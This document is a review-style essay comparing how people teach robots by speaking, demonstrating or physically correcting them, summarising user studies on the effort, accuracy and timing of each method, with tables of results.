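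When a person's words conflict with their demonstration, following the words is sensible if they asked for the blue bowl but demonstrated with the green one only because the blue one was in the dishwasher. It is the wrong choice if they guided the arm to the right spot but said "left" and meant their own left, not the robot's. Always favoring the words or always favoring the demonstration would fail in one of these cases, but a robot that noticed the conflict could ask the person what they meant.

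Wrong guesses about features are harder to notice, and how much harm they do depends on whether physical teaching can undo them. If FLEX adds an unnecessary feature, later demonstrations can give it a weight near zero. But if it removes a feature the person cares about, demonstrations can't restore it, because the weights apply only to features on the list. The person has to notice the problem and mention it. Widening a feature can also cause mistakes. For example, a robot that has learned to keep coffee away from electronics might hesitate to fetch coffee, because a coffee machine is an electronic device too. Context sometimes prevents a wrong guess. When a participant in the driving study said "coin" instead of "cone", QuickLAP still interpreted the word correctly, because there was a cone on the road and no coin.

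Finally, people may not have words for what they want. The paper on FLEX predicts difficulties with fast movements and soft objects, where the relevant features are hard to name, and with personal or counterintuitive preferences, which a language model is unlikely to guess. For example, someone might want their coffee set down right beside the laptop because they drink it there, but a language model could treat that placement as a mistake.

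*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) starts from what the person does. When someone's behaviour changes between two situations, a language model proposes hidden preferences that could explain the change, and it can ask the person if it is uncertain. The person then only has to recognise the right description, which they may be able to do even if they couldn't have come up with it themselves. But the model can only propose preferences that it can put into words, so the robot would still need physical teaching to learn something like how hard to press a lid.

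## What does each channel ask of the person?

A person needs a few seconds and a microphone to tell a robot to keep coffee away from a laptop. To show it, they must be able to move the arm or steer it with a controller, and many robots need far more than one example. To correct it by pushing the arm, they must stand beside the robot and be watching when it goes wrong.

### An hour of work for 38 examples

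Bıyık writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that adapting a general robot policy to a new task usually requires hundreds of demonstrations, mostly given by remote control. The operator in *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) needed about 48 seconds for each one, including putting the objects back, so 150 of them took two hours. Humanoid robots are slower to teach. In *LEGS* (2026), one attempt at the most time-consuming task lasted about 30 seconds, but recording 50 of them took an hour and a half, or 108 seconds each, so the operator spent more than two thirds of that time on something other than demonstrating. If the look of the scene changes, the operator has to record the whole set again.

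Remote control can also take more than one person. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), it took two and yielded 38 demonstrations per person-hour. One person filming their own hands recorded 214 per person-hour, though software then had to convert the videos into movements the robot could make.

Operators also need skill. In *Duet* (2026), the team's most experienced operator steered the robots, sometimes with an assistant to reset the workspace, while anyone could record the demonstrations that involved only people. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) reports that novices move more slowly, make more errors and give less stable demonstrations. *COBALT* (2026) collected over 7,500 demonstrations in five days from more than 50 inexperienced people in nine countries, who steered robots with their smartphones, but the system had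 to train them and filter out poor attempts.

Mixing operators can also increase the number of demonstrations needed. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026), policies trained on recordings by two better and two worse operators needed more demonstrations than the results for each pair alone would predict. This is probably because people do the same task in different ways, which gives the robot conflicting examples to copy.

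Software is starting to take over much of this work. In *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026), a language-model agent rebuilds a task in simulation from one recorded example, then generates more for $0.80 each, after about $26 in set-up costs. Policies trained on these examples succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of human demonstrations. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light, the figures were 87 and 46. In *DREAM* (2026), each generated example was less useful than a human one, but generating them became quicker than recording demonstrations by remote control after 73 demonstrations on one task and 168 on another.

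Most demonstrations in a large set teach the robot how to move, and few add information about what the person wants. If software can supply most of them, the person only needs to provide the one example, scan or sentence that specifies the task.

### Guiding, steering or doing it yourself

The difficulty of giving a single demonstration depends on the method. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot arm three tasks by guiding it with their hands, with a joystick and with gestures in the air. The robot then replayed each recorded demonstration with the objects in the same arrangement.

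| | By hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a peg: time | 17 s | 26 s | 38 s |
| Pick up a peg: successful replays | 88% | 99% | 93% |
| Touch a point with a probe: time | 20 s | 39 s | 42 s |
| Touch a point with a probe: successful replays | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Wrap a cable: time | 24 s | 65 s | 75 s |
| Wrap a cable: successful replays | 58% | 53% | 49% |

With a joystick, people had to break each movement into separate shifts and turns and remember which button did what. They rated its mental demand at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for guiding by hand. All eight people found guiding by hand easiest, but only five would choose it in future, and two preferred gestures. Most replays failed because of slips such as a loose grasp or a forgotten last step, and rarely because the person had misunderstood the task.

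Guiding the arm replaces mental effort with physical effort. *DexDirect* (2026) compared guiding with two remote-control systems. Overall workload was 2.01 for guiding and 3.08 and 3.81 for the other two. Physical demand was the only part of the score on which guiding did worse.

This trade matters more as the number of demonstrations grows. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, asked 12 computer science and engineering students, half of whom had experience training robots, to try guiding and two kinds of remote control. The students needed less practice with guiding and found it less frustrating, yet most would have chosen remote control for collecting a large dataset. For someone who wants to teach their own robot one task, the ease of guiding probably matters more.

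Guiding also doesn't record everything the person does. Li and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations of each kind by one practised person. Guiding gave the best results for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but not for pressing the pump on a bottle of hand sanitiser. The recording contained the arm's positions but not the force that the person's hand had added.

Demonstrating a task without the robot may be the least demanding method. In *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods*, Maric, Zoric and colleagues (2024) had 24 people demonstrate how to draw a simple pattern. Drawing it themselves with a tracked marker was on average eight times faster than guiding the robot's arm and involved half the workload.

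### When a person can't show what they want

Because of the correspondence problem, a robot may be unable to copy a movement that a person performs with their own body. Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* describes a robot that tries to repeat a movement from a video, fails, and then searches for a nearby movement that has the same effect on the objects.

Holding the robot's arm doesn't remove the problem entirely. Vanc and colleagues point out that people tend to watch the gripper and forget the elbow, so they may get the gripper to the right place but leave the arm too twisted for the next step. *Reshaping Robot Trajectories Using Natural Language Commands* (2022) compared four ways for people to change the path of a robot bartender. Guiding and drawing often failed, which the paper attributes to paths the robot's joints could not follow. Language never failed in the study,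 because the software worked out the new path.

Some people can't reach the robot or aren't strong enough to move it. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (2021) names speech as an accessible option for users with physical limitations, though background noise in a factory can make it unusable, and some movements are hard to describe in words.

The task may also be beyond the person's skill. Losey notes that what teachers show is often worse than what they want the robot to learn. Someone whose hands shake can ask a robot not to spill the coffee, but if they demonstrate with a full cup, a robot that copies them will learn to spill some. The joystick user who could not help spilling coffee had the same problem with a robot that infers goals.

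### Talking is easy, teaching by talking less so

In *Interactive Task Learning for Social Robots*, Tyshka and Louie compared telling and showing by having the same fourteen native English speakers teach a talking robot to be a hotel concierge both ways. In one condition, participants explained the job in a dialogue with the robot. In the other, they demonstrated it by acting out conversations with a researcher who played the guest.

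| | Explaining | Acting it out |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (out of 100) | 55.5 | 46.8 |
| People who preferred it | 5 | 9 |
| Appropriate replies by the robot afterwards | 47.6% | 39.3% |
| The same, ignoring speech-recognition errors | 54.5% | 60.8% |

The difference in workload was not statistically significant, but the two methods led to different mistakes. People who acted out the job forgot cases. Many showed what to do when a guest wanted to check in but not when the guest said no. The dialogue system prevented this by asking for other cases after each condition, but people who explained often linked steps by accident, so that one robot would describe the hotel's amenities only straight after a question about checking in. Some people repeated a phrase the robot couldn't interpret as many as seven times, and a few gave up. Programming experience made no measurable difference.

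The robot's language software is now very old. A current model would understand the phrases and could probably guess that amenities have nothing to do with checking in. It would have more trouble with things people never mention. As *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* points out, someone who asks for coffee rarely says which features of the journey matter. Teachers also often leave things out when they can't see what the learner sees, as in the games with hidden colours and shapes.

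Speaking doesn't always save time on a single correction. Kwon and colleagues took about as long to write each sentence as an operator takes to give one demonstration by remote control, so the time saved came from reusing the sentences. Bıyık reports that robots learned preferences almost twice as fast from spoken-style comments as from comparisons, because the person had to watch only one movement instead of two. The QuickLAP driving study suggests that talking while steering adds little burden.

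People who can choose how to teach a robot may avoid demonstrating altogether. In *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025) recruited 33 people on a university campus to teach a robot arm minigolf. Fifteen could only say which of two strokes they preferred. The other 18 could also demonstrate a stroke by guiding the arm, mark a stroke as one to imitate or avoid, and adjust settings such as speed. Only two of the 18 completed a demonstration, while about 94% marked strokes to avoid. The extra options greatly improved results, with a median of 26.5 successful strokes out of 80, against 5 for the group that could only state preferences.

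Beierling and colleagues suggest that people found demonstrating too much effort, felt intimidated by the robot or didn't see the benefit. But in Mehta and Losey's study, everyone kept demonstrating when they could have corrected the robot instead. The minigolf players had no option to speak, but they could give most of their feedback by clicking a button, so convenience may explain the difference.

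### Watching for the moment to push

To correct a robot physically, people have to pay attention for as long as it is moving, and how they use that attention depends on how good they think the robot is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise an arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm at any time. For half of the participants, the robot was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts, and for the other half in 25%.

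The researchers also varied how legible the movements were, meaning how early an observer could tell where the arm was going. Some movements were short and direct, some exaggerated their direction to make the target obvious, and some headed for the wrong hole first. The researchers expected people to trust the better robot and so correct it later and miss more of its mistakes. They found the opposite:

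| | Robot that succeeds 25% of the time | Robot that succeeds 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at first correction, exaggerated movements | 4% | 16% |
| Path remaining at first correction, direct movements | 5% | 14% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. Legibility affected the timing of interventions only in combination with competence, and had no significant effect on how well people predicted failures.

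This matters for robots that treat silence as approval. Of the poor robot's 64 attempts, 48 would have failed. People left about 5 of those uncorrected, along with nearly all of the 16 successes, so about a quarter of the uncorrected attempts were failures. For the good robot, the share is about 1%. By the error rates in the paper's table, silence is less reliable when the robot is poor, which is also when it has the most to learn. The paper advises designers to trust silence less when the robot is good, and reports shares of 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one, but those figures don't fit the table.

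People also tend to push late. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people doing the same task and found that many waited until the end of the movement. Knowing when someone took hold of the arm helped a robot guess the intended hole sooner, but this benefit disappeared when the latest corrections were included. A model that used several features of the movement, such as whether it headed straight for the target, also predicted people's interventions better than one that used only its efficiency. This is a problem for robots that interpret the timing of a push using the Boltzmann model with efficiency alone.

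Both studies recruited from a university community and told participants, falsely, that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus. The participants had a reason to pay attention and nothing else to do. If a robot at home made one mistake in every twenty movements, and each movement took 15 seconds, its owner would have to watch for five minutes to give one useful push. The owner would probably also miss more mistakes than these participants did.

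### Knowing what the robot can see

A person who speaks to a robot has to guess what it perceives, and people tend to overestimate this. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, note that people have a field of view of more than 180 degrees, while the camera of Pepper, a common humanoid robot, covers about 54. In an earlier study by the group, someone asked a busy robot to pass a cup at the far end of the table. The cup was outside the robot's view, but participants assumed the robot could see it. If they had known it couldn't, they could have asked for "the cup on the right". In the new experiment, with 41 people, virtual blocks marking the edges of the robot's view on the table gave people the most accurate idea of what it could see.

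Guiding the arm to the cup temporarily avoids this problem, because the person can see where the cup is. But if the camera never captures the cup, the robot has recorded only a path, which will be useless once the cup moves.

People also need to know what the robot can do. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, showed 112 online participants real results from general-purpose robots. Participants felt better able to judge a robot when they had its success rate or a description of how it typically fails. Developers publish these descriptions less often than success rates. Most participants saw only videos of tasks in laboratories, so the study doesn't show whether this information would help them supervise a robot in their own kitchen.

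Teachers find it even harder to see what the robot has learned. Losey describes today's robots as black boxes to their teachers, who can't tell which part of a task needs another example. A robot can give them a hint by saying what it is unsure about, as Merker and colleagues' robot does. The robot's questions made no clear difference to people's workload, perhaps because nobody was under time pressure and the work was already light.
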